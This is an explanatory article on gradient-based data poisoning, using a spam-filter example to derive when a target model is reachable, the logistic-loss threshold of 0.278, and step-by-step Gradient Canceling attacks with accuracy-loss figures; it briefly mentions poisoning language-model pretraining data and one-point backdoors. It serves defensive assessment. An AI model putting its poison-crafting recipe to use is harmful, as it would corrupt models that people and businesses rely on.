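# Gradient-based data poisoning: which models an attacker can reach, and how regularisation, norm bounds and robust aggregation change that

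## What a gradient-based poisoning attack does and what it means to reach a model

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the resulting machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. Many systems learn from material that outsiders supply, such as web pages, user feedback or malware samples, so an attacker can poison them without breaking in. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker calculates the poisoned examples using gradients, the directions of steepest change that training also uses.

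Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 1,000 emails that its own staff labelled and 30 labelled emails that strangers sent in. The 30 may be harmless, or one attacker who knows how the filter learns may have written them all. In that case, a sum of gradients determines how far the attacker can move the filter.

### How a poison point acts on training

The filter uses a list of numbers, its parameters w, to compute a "spam" score from the text of an email. A loss function measures how badly the score fits the email's label. The loss is small when the score strongly favours the correct label and large when it strongly favours the wrong one. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small.

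The gradient of the loss on one email is a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. Gradient descent averages these vectors over the examples and takes a small step the opposite way:

new w = old w − η × (average gradient over the 1,030 emails)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Most trainers use stochastic gradient descent, which averages the gradient over a small random batch at each step, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) writes the rule in that form. When the average gradient over all the data is zero, the full-batch update leaves w unchanged, and w is called a stationary point. For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, such as that of logistic regression, every stationary point is a minimum. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so a stationary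 point may also be a saddle point or a maximum.

An email's wording affects training only through the gradient the email contributes. With 30 poison emails in a training set of 1,030, gradient descent averages their 30 gradients with the other 1,000. Two emails with the same gradient at every w are interchangeable, so the attacker has to find emails whose gradients add up to the right vector.

A data poisoner submits only data, and the trainer computes the gradient, so the poisoner can't produce every possible gradient. In distributed learning, where many computers share the training, each participant sends in gradients directly, and a malicious one can send any vector. The literature calls this a gradient attack, which is easily confused with a gradient-based attack. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) identifies the poisoner's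 restricted choice of gradients as the fundamental difference between data poisoning and gradient attacks, once both attackers may act equally often. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers to set, while an ordinary image network has millions of parameters, so the gradients that images can produce fill only a small part of the space of possible gradients.

### What "reachable" means

An attacker can begin by choosing a target model, w, that training should end at, such as a spam filter that lets half of all spam through. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out when training on a mix of clean and poisoned data can stop at w.

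Let g be the clean gradient, the average gradient over the 1,000 trusted emails at w. Clean training would not have stopped at w, so g is not zero, and left to themselves the trusted emails would push the parameters away. Let p be the average gradient of the 30 poison emails at the same w. Training can rest at w only if the two groups balance:

1,000·g + 30·p = 0, which is the same as g + ε·p = 0

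The poisoning ratio ε is the number of poison points divided by the number of clean ones, here 0.03. The poison must therefore have an average gradient of −g/ε, which is opposite to the average clean gradient g and 33 times as long. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) describes indiscriminate attacks similarly, as having poison gradients that are much longer than the clean ones and opposite in direction. A single poison email need not stand out, though, because the gradients of individual clean emails partly cancel in the average, and many of them may be much longer than g.

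A target model is reachable when some permitted choice of poison points satisfies the balance. This depends on the clean data, the loss, the target, the poisoning ratio and the feasible set, which contains every poison point the attacker may submit.

For example, suppose a trainer uses a model with one parameter, w, to estimate the mean of 1,000 measurements, which happens to be 0. The loss is the squared loss ½(z − w)², as in the toy example in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025), so the gradient for a measurement z is w − z. An attacker adds 30 measurements to move the estimate to w = 1. The clean gradients average 1 at that point, so the 30 poisoned gradients must average −33.3 to cancel them, which means the poisoned measurements must average 34.3. The attacker can reach the target if nothing prevents them from submitting such values.

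If the trainer now rejects any measurement outside the range from −10 to 10, 30 poison points can raise the mean to at most 300/1,030, about 0.29, which happens when they all equal 10. Reaching the target w = 1 requires ε to be at least 1/9, which takes 112 poison points. This minimum ε is the target's threshold, τ. Lu and colleagues show that common classifiers can have such a threshold even when the attacker may submit any point, while least-squares regression with unrestricted data has none.

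The definition requires only that the gradient be zero at w. Lu and colleagues chose this condition because the loss of a network is not convex, and they note that one could add requirements on curvature or stability. A network trained from random parameters may settle somewhere else even when w is reachable, so they retrain from scratch to see what an attack achieves. The definition also does not address how hard the poison is to find.

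A filter may still be vulnerable even if one bad model is proved unreachable, because a neighbouring model that misclassifies nearly the same emails may have a lower threshold. Lu and colleagues allow for this by letting the attacker name a set of acceptable targets, and the attack succeeds if any of them is reachable.

"Reachable" has another meaning in work on proofs. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues use "reachable set" for all the parameter vectors that a given training run could end at under some permitted change to the data, with the starting parameters and data order fixed. A run that stops after 500 steps may end where the gradient is far from zero, so a model can be reachable under one definition and not the other.

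### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Results on poisoning mean little without one.

A poisoning attack is usually either indiscriminate, aiming to lower accuracy overall, or targeted, aiming to change the prediction on chosen test examples and leave the rest alone. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also lists the names "untargeted" and "availability attack" for the indiscriminate kind and "integrity attack" for the targeted kind. Testing on validation data will reveal that a filter has lost ten points of accuracy, but it can miss a targeted attack. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a luggage scanner that passes every routine evaluation and fails only on the attacker's own bag. Backdoor attacks plant a trigger that the attacker later adds to test inputs, so they need control over those inputs as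 well as over training data.

Studies differ widely in what they assume the attacker knows. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) assume perfect knowledge of the training data, the features, the loss, the model and any defence. They concede that this is unrealistic in most cases but use it to study the worst case. The attacker of Geiping and colleagues knows the network's architecture but not its random initialisation or the order of the batches. The attacker in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) knows much less, and can only post on the web without knowing which pages the developer of a language model will collect. A limit proved for an attacker with perfect knowledge also holds for any attacker who knows less, provided the other assumptions are the same. An attack that fails because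 the attacker knows too little is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, since another attacker may know more.

Papers define the poisoning budget differently. For the spam filter, ε is 30/1,000, or 0.03, while the share of poison in the whole set, ε/(1+ε), is 30/1,030, or about 0.029. That difference is small, but at ε = 1 the share is one half, so "100% poison" does not mean that the whole training set is poisoned. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) divides the number of poisoned examples by the size of the training set. Bose and colleagues use ε for the probability that an arriving example is poison, which corresponds to the share. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, count the examples that an attacker may alter or replace. Replacement also removes clean gradients,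 so swapping 30 of the 1,000 trusted emails leaves 970 and raises ε to 0.031.

The loosest rule on permitted points lets the attacker submit any valid data, such as any image with pixel values from 0 to 255. Tighter rules keep each poisoned example close to a genuine one. Geiping and colleagues let each pixel change by at most 16 steps, or 8 in their main ImageNet tests, so that a human checker still sees a correctly labelled picture. This is called a clean-label attack. A label-flipping attack changes only the labels. Tightening the rule can only shrink the set of reachable models, as the measurements between −10 and 10 showed.

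### Poison fixed once and poison recomputed at every step

The strangers' emails arrive before training starts, and the attacker cannot change them afterwards. Each email's gradient changes as the model's parameters change, so the attacker has to choose a text that works throughout training. Bose and colleagues call this static poisoning. Their dynamic attacker observes the model during training and fits each new poison point to the current parameters. This is possible when a developer keeps updating a model on new user feedback. Bose and colleagues cite earlier work in which dynamic attackers did more damage than static ones.

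Bouaziz and colleagues also study the per-step attacker. Their attacker knows the model's weights at every iteration and adds newly made poison to each clean batch, up to a fixed share, without seeing the batch. They gave the poisoner this freedom to allow a fair comparison with attackers who send malicious gradients, who have always had it. They found that a small share of poison can reduce a neural network to guessing, but this result applies to an attacker who intervenes throughout training. It does not show that 30 emails in a file could do the same, and Bouaziz and colleagues write that earlier one-time attacks on networks had not brought a model down to chance level. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a limit proved for one-time poison may not hold for a system that learns continuously from its users.

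The gap narrows when the attacker can predict the run. An attacker who knows the random seed and the data can simulate training beforehand and gains nothing by watching it. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues say their full-knowledge setting covers adaptive attackers. But their formulation gives each altered example a single version for the entire run, so an attacker who could rewrite an email between two passes over the data would have more freedom than it allows.

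### Where the attacks come from and how they find their points

The systematic study of gradient-based poisoning starts with Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. Biggio and colleagues copied an example from one class, flipped its label, and derived how the trained machine would change if that point moved slightly. They then moved the point in the direction that most increased the loss on validation data, updated the machine, and repeated. With a linear machine, the validation loss could grow without limit as the point moved outwards, so they had to confine the point to a bounded region. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training examples, a single point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The models were tiny by present standards,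 but later attacks followed the same approach.

Later attacks find their points in three main ways:

- **Differentiating through training.** The attacker treats the finished model as a function of the poison and computes how a small change in the poison would alter it, which Muñoz-González, Wongrassamee and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, extended to neural networks by reversing the training steps.
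- **Aligning gradients.** Geiping and colleagues, who judged it intractable to differentiate through the full training of a deep network, choose poison whose gradient points the same way as the gradient of the target image under the attacker's label.
- **Cancelling gradients.** Lu and colleagues fix the target model first and adjust the poison until g + ε·p is as close to zero as they can get it.

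### Defences, notation and the order of work

Four defences recur, and each changes either the balance of gradients or how training uses it. L2 regularisation adds (β/2) times the squared length of the parameter vector w to the average loss, which pulls the parameters towards zero at every step. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the parameters' absolute values and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. A norm bound is a hard limit ρ on the length of w, and training brings the parameters back whenever a step would carry them beyond it. The models within this limit form the feasible set of target models, which is distinct from the feasible set of poison points. Robust aggregation replaces the average of the per-example gradients with an estimate, such as a median, that a minority of bad gradients can shift only by a limited amount.

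| Symbol | Meaning | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Poison points divided by clean points | 30/1,000 = 0.03 |
| ε/(1+ε) | Share of poison in the whole set | 30/1,030 ≈ 0.029 |
| w | Target model | A filter that passes half of all spam |
| g | Clean gradient at w | Average over the 1,000 trusted emails |
| τ | Threshold of w | Above 0.03, w is out of reach |
| β | Penalty weight of L2 regularisation | Zero if there is no penalty |
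| ρ | Norm bound | Longest w that training permits |

To assess the filter, the company first defines the threat as someone who may know everything about the training and can submit up to 30 emails once, with any text and either label. It picks some models it would consider failures and computes the threshold τ of each. If τ exceeds 0.03, no attack within the budget can make that model a resting point of training. For the others, the company runs a test attack and retrains from scratch on the mixed data, since a small gradient at w does not guarantee that training ends there. It then sets the penalty, the norm bound or the aggregation rule, and tests again with an attacker who knows about the change.

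An attack may fail only because the search for it was poor, so the next step is to seek a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated budget can do more than a stated amount of damage. Most certificates overstate the possible damage because they overestimate what the attacker can do. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues compute the worst attack and the exact limit together, but so far only for small, linear models. In most assessments, a gap will remain between the damage done by the best attack found and the limit set by the proof. The company should report both figures, along with the assumed budget, permitted emails, attacker's knowledge and timing.

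## How to compute the share of poison a target model requires

How much poison a target model needs depends on how large a gradient one training example can contribute. Under least squares, that gradient can be arbitrarily large, so the threshold τ is zero. Under the logistic loss, the relevant part of the gradient never exceeds 0.278, so the attacker may need many poison points. Lu and colleagues derived both results by working out which average gradients the poison can have at the target.

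### The gradients that poison can produce

For training to stay at the target w, the poison's average gradient p must equal −g/ε. The attainable set contains every value of p that the attacker can produce with permitted poison. The target is reachable exactly when −g/ε lies in that set.

The attainable set is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its members. If one batch of poison has average gradient p₁ and another has p₂, the average gradient of a mixture lies on the segment between them, at a point determined by the proportions. A batch of 30 emails allows only certain proportions. Lu and colleagues avoid this complication by treating the poison as a distribution instead of a list.

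A threshold exists because of convexity. Suppose 30 poison emails can hold the spam filter at w against 1,000 trusted emails, and the attacker can now send 60. The attacker can send about 31 poison emails of the same kind and 29 copies of ordinary trusted emails, which keeps the ratio of poison to ordinary emails nearly the same. A target reachable at one poisoning ratio therefore stays reachable at every higher one, as long as the attacker may submit ordinary examples. If the attainable set does not contain zero, no amount of poison is enough.

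### From a vector to one number

A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so it looks hard to check whether −g/ε is attainable. For a linear model with a single output, one number settles it. Such a model computes a score ⟨w,x⟩, the inner product of the parameters w and the features x: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The loss depends on the features only through this score, so the gradient on an example is x multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the score. Taking the inner product with w gives

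⟨w, gradient⟩ = score × slope

and the balance becomes

⟨w,g⟩ + ε·⟨w,p⟩ = 0

The number ⟨w,g⟩ is the rate at which the clean loss would rise if every parameter grew by the same percentage. If it is positive, the clean data favour a shorter w, and the poison has to favour a longer one. Let M be the most that one permitted example can contribute towards lengthening w, which is the largest possible value of −(score × slope). The average over the poison cannot exceed M, so the attacker needs

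ε ≥ ⟨w,g⟩/M

If ⟨w,g⟩ is negative, the poison has to shorten w. The usual classification losses do not limit how strongly it can do so, because an example far on the wrong side of the decision boundary has a very large gradient.

So far the condition is only necessary, since two vectors can agree along w and differ in every other direction. An attacker who can choose features freely can make it sufficient by placing all the poison on the line through the origin in the direction of g. The poison gradients are then multiples of g, so if together they cancel g along w, they cancel it in every direction. Lu and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient for linear models when the attacker may submit any point.

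### Least squares: no threshold

The squared loss ½(⟨w,x⟩ − y)² has the gradient (⟨w,x⟩ − y)·x with respect to w. The features x = p with the label y = ⟨w,p⟩ − 1 produce any gradient p the attacker wants, because ⟨w,x⟩ − y then equals 1. The attainable set is therefore the whole space, so τ = 0 for every target.

With 30 poison points among 1,000 clean ones, the attacker submits 30 copies of x = −33.3·g. A single point at x = −1,000·g has the same effect. The attacker can always compensate for having fewer points by making them more extreme. Lu and colleagues attacked a regression on two-dimensional data and reached the target model at every poisoning ratio they tried, with the poison lying farther from the clean data at lower ratios.

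An L2 penalty does not change this. It adds a multiple of w to the gradient, which is a fixed vector once the attacker has chosen the target, so the attacker only has to cancel a slightly different vector. A penalty has more effect on attacks against classifiers. Replacing the squared error with the absolute error doesn't help either. The slope of the loss then never exceeds 1, but the attacker can still make x as long as necessary. Lu and colleagues find a zero threshold for every unbounded convex loss on the difference between prediction and label. The earlier example of estimating a mean had a threshold only because the trainer rejected extreme measurements.

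### Logistic loss: where 0.278 comes from

For a classifier with two classes, let the label be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and let the margin t be the label times the score. The margin is positive when the filter is right and grows with its confidence. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−t)), and an example with margin t contributes

t/(1 + e^t)

towards lengthening w. This is negative for a misclassified example. It is 0.19 at t = 0.5, 0.27 at t = 1, 0.24 at t = 2 and only 0.03 at t = 5, because an example that the model already classifies with great confidence has almost no gradient.

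Setting the derivative to zero locates the peak:

1 + e^t = t·e^t, or (t − 1)·e^t = 1

The solution is t ≈ 1.278. Substituting e^t = 1/(t − 1) into t/(1 + e^t) leaves t − 1, so the largest value is 0.278. Mathematicians write this number as W(1/e), where Lambert's function W(z) is the solution u of u·e^u = z. The threshold is therefore

τ = max(⟨w,g⟩/0.278, 0)

A margin of 1.278 corresponds to a probability of 78%. An attacker who can only just reach the target model has to fill the whole budget with examples that the target model would classify correctly with about that probability. Badly misclassified examples would push the parameters in the wrong direction.

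The company can compute τ without any training. It runs the target filter over the 1,000 trusted emails, computes t for each, averages −t/(1 + e^t) to get ⟨w,g⟩, and divides that average by 0.278.

Suppose half of the trusted emails are spam, and the target passes half of the spam and all the legitimate mail, so it is right 75% of the time. If it assigns 88% probability to each decision (margins of 2 and −2), ⟨w,g⟩ is 0.26 and τ is 0.94. The attacker would need 940 emails but has 30. If the target assigns 73% to the same decisions (margins of 1 and −1), τ is zero. When all margins have the same size, ⟨w,g⟩ equals that size times the amount by which the assigned probability exceeds the accuracy, so τ is positive only if the target is overconfident.

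Most filters also have a bias, a parameter added to every score, which the formulas treat as the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1. The exact condition assumes that the attacker can choose every feature, but a real attacker cannot change this one, so the bias needs a further check. Its gradient on an email is the spam probability that the model assigns minus the email's label, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, so it never exceeds 1 in size. For the clean and poisoned emails' gradients on the bias to cancel, ε must exceed the gap between the average spam probability that the target assigns to the clean emails and the true share of spam among them.

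| Probability assigned to each decision | τ from ⟨w,g⟩ | Minimum ε from the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| 73% | 0 | 0.12 |
| 55% | 0 | 0.025 |

All three filters let the same spam through. An attacker with 30 emails certainly can't reach the filters in the top two rows, but neither check rules out the filter at 55%.

### An example with three training points

Lu and colleagues work through the smallest data set on which logistic regression has a finite best fit. It has positive examples at −1 and 1 and a negative example at 0. The model has a slope and a bias, and clean training gives w = (0, ln 2), so the model assigns every point a 2/3 probability of being positive.

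A target of twice this vector, w = (0, 2 ln 2), assigns every point a probability of 4/5. All margins have size 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386 and the accuracy is 2/3, so ⟨w,g⟩ = 1.386 × (4/5 − 2/3) ≈ 0.185. Dividing by 0.278 gives τ ≈ 0.664. Lu and colleagues, who use rounded constants, report 0.67.

With three clean points, this means the attacker needs at least two poison points. Two ordinary ones are enough, such as another positive example at −1 and another at 1. The data then contain four positives and one negative, so the best constant probability is 4/5.

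The original fit (0, ln 2) needs no poison, and any shorter multiple of it has a threshold of zero. Lu and colleagues also ran Gradient Canceling, their attack based on the balance equation, at a ratio of 0.52, but it failed to cancel the gradient at the target with every step size they tried. When they divided the target by 1.1, which lowers τ to 0.51, the attack succeeded immediately.

They repeated the test on 200 noisy copies of four points in the plane, using a grid of target models that each misclassify everything. The attack took accuracy from 100% to 0% only when ε was at least τ. Results were similar with ten features and with images of the digits 1 and 7, although τ matched the results less closely as the number of features grew. Lu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the attack's search converging less easily in higher dimensions.

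### Other losses, more classes and neural networks

The same recipe gives a ceiling M for other losses.

| Loss | Ceiling M on lengthening w | Threshold when ⟨w,g⟩ > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared or absolute error | None | 0 |
| Logistic | 0.278, at t = 1.278 | ⟨w,g⟩/0.278 |
| Exponential (AdaBoost) | 0.368, at t = 1 | ⟨w,g⟩/0.368 |
| Hinge (support vector machine) | 1, at t = 1 | ⟨w,g⟩ |
| Cross-entropy, ten classes | 1.10 | At least ⟨w,g⟩/1.10 |

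A higher ceiling does not by itself make a loss easier to attack, because ⟨w,g⟩ also differs between losses.

Lu and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the ceiling is zero. Their loss is flat for every correctly classified example, so lengthening w never lowers the loss on any example. No amount of poison can therefore produce a target with a positive ⟨w,g⟩, which here means one that misclassifies some of the clean data. This loss is impractical for training, since a model with all its parameters at zero already minimises it.

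Cross-entropy is the usual loss for more than two classes. With one score per class, an example contributes most to lengthening w when the correct class's score exceeds each of the other c − 1 scores by the same amount t. That contribution is (c − 1)·t/(e^t + c − 1), which is the logistic formula when c = 2. Its maximum over t is W((c − 1)/e), where W is the Lambert W function. This is about 1.10 for ten classes and 3.15 for 200.

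Here the condition is necessary but may not be sufficient, because the balance has to hold for every entry of the parameter matrix, whereas ⟨w,g⟩ combines all the entries into one sum. The gradient of a single example is a matrix of rank one, so with ten classes the attacker may need up to nine different poison points to cancel g. Against a two-class linear model, the attacker needs only one point, repeated as often as necessary.

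A neural network's last layer applies a linear model to the features learned by the earlier layers. Lu and colleagues apply the cross-entropy condition to the last layer and ignore the rest of the balance. This gives a valid minimum share of poison, but the true requirement may be much higher because the earlier layers have to balance as well. Lu and colleagues point out that other weighted sums of the last layer's entries would also give valid minimums, so searching over these sums could raise the minimum.

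To compute their published thresholds for ten-class problems, they divide by the two-class constant, 0.278, instead of 1.10, because they found that it predicted the outcome of attacks much better. For logistic regression on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they report τ = 1.15, but the proven minimum is 0.29. Between those values, the evidence that an attacker cannot reach the target is experimental.

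### Less confident models are easier to reach

Halving all the parameters of a linear classifier halves every score but changes no decisions, because a decision depends only on the sign of the score or on which class scores highest. The training loss, however, depends on the size of the scores. As w shrinks towards zero, so does ⟨w,g⟩, while the ceiling of 0.278 does not change. An attacker who cares only about decisions can therefore target the same model with its parameters scaled down.

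Lu and colleagues tested this on MNIST by halving their target parameters, rerunning the attack and retraining from scratch. The arrows in the table point from the original target to the halved one, and accuracy drops are in percentage points.

| Model | τ (two-class constant) | Drop at ε = 0.03 | Drop at ε = 0.1 | Drop at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.15 → 0.54 | 23.0 → 44.1 | 63.8 → 67.2 | 67.0 → 79.6 |
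| Three-layer network | 2.48 → 1.41 | 6.1 → 9.3 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 12.1 → 15.3 |
| Convolutional network | 0.98 → 0.42 | 9.6 → 12.0 | 20.1 → 21.6 | 23.8 → 24.6 |

A threshold limits which parameters an attacker can reach, but it does not limit the damage. For logistic regression, the damage at 3% poison nearly doubled, although 3% is far below the halved target's threshold of about 0.14, even with the ten-class constant. The retrained model therefore cannot have been the halved target, so training must have ended at some other bad model. At ε = 1, the retrained model lost 80 points, more than the 71 that the target itself would have lost.

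The same point follows from convexity for two classes. A logistic model with all its parameters at zero gives each class a probability of 50% and has a loss of 0.693. Because the clean loss is convex, its value at any reachable w is at most 0.693 + 0.278·ε. With 30 poison emails among 1,000, the attacker cannot push the average clean loss above about 0.70. This bound does not rule out a model that gets every email wrong, since such a model has a loss of only 0.695 if its confidence is 50.1% on each email.

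The attacker needs extreme points to exploit this, and a trainer can reject them. Suppose there is one feature and no bias, and that label times feature equals 1 for every clean example. Any positive w then classifies every clean example correctly, and any negative w gets them all wrong. The table gives the thresholds for three wrong models when the attacker may use any feature value, only values up to 10 in size, or only values up to 1 in size.

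| Target w | Any value | Up to 10 | Up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| −0.1 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| −0.01 | 0.018 | 0.106 | 1.01 |

Without a limit on example size, τ falls towards zero as the target w shrinks. With a limit of 10, τ never falls below 0.1, and with a limit of 1, the poison always has to outnumber the clean data. This is because when w is short, even the largest permitted example has only a small margin and therefore a small pull, so the attacker's strength shrinks along with the target.

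### Can a single poison point reach any model?

A single poison point can move least squares to any target, but the same may not be true of undefended logistic regression, even though two results together seem to imply it. The first is an older proof, cited by Bouaziz and colleagues, that one malicious participant who may send any gradient can wreck training that averages the gradients. The second is from *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022), which shows that data poisoning can do whatever a converging gradient attack can do when the losses are convex.

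A one-dimensional example, worked out here by hand and not taken from those papers, shows that a single poison point cannot always supply the required gradient under logistic loss. Let the target be w = 1, and suppose the clean gradients there add up to 1, so the poison must supply −1. A point with feature x and label y supplies −yx/(1 + e^(yx)), which is never below −0.278 for any x and either label, so one point is not enough. Four points with yx = 0.815 are enough, since each supplies −0.25. Under least squares, the single point x = 1, y = 2 supplies exactly −1.

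The equivalence theorem is consistent with this check because it does not limit how much data the attacker may supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues study personalised federated learning, in which each user trains a model on their own data and a shared model is fitted to all the users' models. They assume that a user who supplies enough data will get the personal model they want. An attacker can therefore supply data that produces a chosen personal model, which then pulls the shared model towards it. When the system penalises the squared distance between the two models, that pull grows with the distance, without limit. In ordinary training on pooled data, each poison point affects the model directly, and its contribution is bounded.

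A weaker form of the single-point claim does hold, because of the scaling effect. One unrestricted point can make a linear model without a bias produce any pattern of decisions it can express, though with very low confidence. For example, if label times feature is 1 for each of 1,000 clean examples and the attacker adds one example for which it is −2,000, training ends at w ≈ −0.00055 and the model misclassifies all 1,000 clean examples.

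*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that when the clean examples have no component in the direction of the poison point, the best linear classifier with the poison gives every clean example the same output as the best one without it. In that case, one point can add a hidden response in that direction, but the attacker can't choose the rest of the model.

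### Limits of the threshold

In their replies to the conference's reviewers (*ICML 2023 rebuttal*), Lu and colleagues describe the zero-gradient condition as necessary and sufficient for convex losses. For networks, it gives only a lower limit on the poison required, because training may end at parameters other than the target's. They considered a stricter definition but rejected it because nobody could compute it for a network.

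If the rules on poison points are tightened, τ is still a valid minimum, but τ = 0 becomes less informative because the points it relies on may no longer be allowed.

The formula also assumes that the attacker adds data without removing any clean examples. If the attacker can replace some of them, the company has to recompute g on the examples that remain. Lu and colleagues compared the two attacks at 3% poison on MNIST, removing clean images at random. Logistic regression lost 23.1 points when the poison replaced clean images and 23.0 when it was only added. An attacker who picked the most important examples to remove would probably do better.

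The company's hardest problem is choosing which targets to test. To rule out every filter that passes half of all spam, it would have to find the lowest threshold among them, which Lu and colleagues warn may be infeasible when the set of bad models is large. A later paper, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, uses the same necessary condition for a narrower goal, to compute a minimum poisoning ratio for a single test example.

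## How to test a model with a gradient-based attack

A threshold above the budget rules out only one bad model. To find out how far the strangers' 30 emails could lower accuracy, the company has to run the attack itself. It chooses bad filters as targets, discards those out of reach, optimises the poison emails for the rest, retrains, and measures the accuracy lost.

### Choosing targets by overwriting the weights

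Lu and colleagues take most of their targets from gradient-based parameter corruption, a method that Sun and colleagues introduced in 2020. It starts from the cleanly trained weights, follows the gradient to increase the loss, and overwrites the weights with the result, without any poison or retraining. A limit, ε_w, caps the size of the change relative to the clean weights, so at ε_w = 0.5 the change can be at most half as large as the weights. An attacker who can only submit data can't do this, but an assessor can use it to find harmful models close to the clean one. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three MNIST models lost.

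| Model | Clean accuracy | ε_w = 0.01 | ε_w = 0.1 | ε_w = 0.5 | ε_w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.4% | 0.4 | 2.6 | 22.6 | 70.9 |
| Three-layer network | 98.0% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 66.9 |
| Convolutional network | 99.1% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 24.8 | 86.2 |

A larger ε_w gives a more harmful target but also a higher τ, because the clean data produce a larger gradient at a worse model. An assessor therefore needs a series of targets with different values of ε_w, including some made by changing the weights at random. At ε_w = 0.1, random changes lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 27.1 points, compared with 0.4 for the gradient method, although the gradient method did more harm at ε_w = 1.

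A large change to a model's weights can do little damage. Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA), an earlier poisoning attack by the same three researchers, changed the logistic regression's weights by 2.45 times their size but lowered its accuracy by only 2.8 points.

### Discarding targets that are out of reach

Lu and colleagues compute τ for every target in the series and drop those whose τ exceeds the budget. They run the attack on the others and keep the targets for which the attack's objective falls below a tenth of its starting value. From these they choose the target that reduces accuracy on validation data the most.

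With more than two classes, an assessor should compute τ from the proven ceiling, not the two-class constant, 0.278. For example, Lu and colleagues took the logistic regression that TGDA had produced at ε = 1 and made it the target of a new attack. If TGDA's retraining had converged, that model is reachable at ε = 1 by definition, but the two-class constant gives it a threshold of 2.33, compared with 0.59 from the proven ceiling.

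A discarded target can still be worth aiming at, because retraining may end at some other bad model. In Lu and colleagues' main experiments at ε = 0.03, the proven ceilings put every target out of reach, but accuracy still fell. The company can therefore state that 30 emails cannot produce the discarded filters, but it should still aim test attacks at some of them and at scaled-down copies, which are easier to reach.

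### Optimising the poison with Gradient Canceling

Gradient Canceling, the attack that Lu and colleagues built on the balance equation, keeps the target w fixed and searches for poison points that minimise

½‖g + ε·p‖²

Here g and p are the average clean and poison gradients at w, as before. The vector inside the bars, r = g + ε·p, is the residual, the part of the clean gradient that the poison has not yet cancelled. The attack runs as follows:

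1. Compute g once, at the target.
2. Start with as many poison points as the budget allows, copied from random clean examples.
3. Compute p and the residual r.
4. Move each poison point z a little in the direction that shrinks the residual: new z = old z − (step size/n) × D·r, where n is the number of clean examples and D holds the derivatives of the point's loss gradient with respect to its features.
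5. Project the points onto the feasible set, so that a pixel at 1.2 goes back to 1 if 1 is the maximum. Then return to step 3.

Because w never changes, the loop contains no training. Computing the product D·r takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient, since standard software can do it without writing out D. Lu and colleagues ran 1,000 passes and changed only the images, not the labels. For emails, the projection also has to replace impossible word counts, such as 2.7 or −1, with non-negative whole numbers.

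In the earlier example of estimating a mean, the target was w = 1, the clean gradient was 1, and the attacker had 30 measurements to add to 1,000. If the 30 start with a mean of 0, the residual is 1 + 0.03 × 1 = 1.03. Each pass of the loop raises the poison measurements until they average 34.3 and the residual is zero. If the trainer rejects everything above 10, the projection holds the measurements at 10, and the residual stops at 1 + 0.03 × (1 − 10) = 0.73.

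The search is harder for a network. Minimising the objective over all distributions of poison is a convex problem, so every local minimum is global. Optimising the positions of 30 points is generally not convex, and the search can stall. Lu and colleagues describe an alternative that repeatedly adds the point whose gradient most opposes the residual. They decided against it because finding that point can be just as difficult for a network, and the attacker must still turn the resulting weighted distribution into a list of examples.

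### How much accuracy the attack costs

Lu and colleagues tested Gradient Canceling on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). They used ResNets, a common type of deep image network, for the two photograph datasets. They retrained each model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data until it converged, with the same random seed for every attack. The attacker knew the clean data and the architecture, and the poisoned images could have pixel values outside the normal range.

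They compared it with two other attacks. The first, TGDA, has no target model. It alternates between a training step, which lowers the model's loss on the mixed data, and an attack step, which changes the poison to raise the loss on validation data. For the attack step, it has to estimate how the trained model would respond to a small change in the poison. The estimate combines the effect of the poison on the training gradient, the inverse of the training loss's curvature, and the gradient of the validation loss. The second is gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues designed to target single test images rather than to lower overall accuracy.

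The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, at ε = 0.03, 0.1 and 1.

| Data and model | Gradient Canceling | TGDA | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 23.0 / 63.8 / 67.0 | 2.8 / 4.0 / 9.0 | 3.3 / 8.1 / 12.1 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 9.6 / 20.1 / 23.8 | 1.1 / 1.3 / 4.8 | 2.0 / 3.8 / 6.9 |
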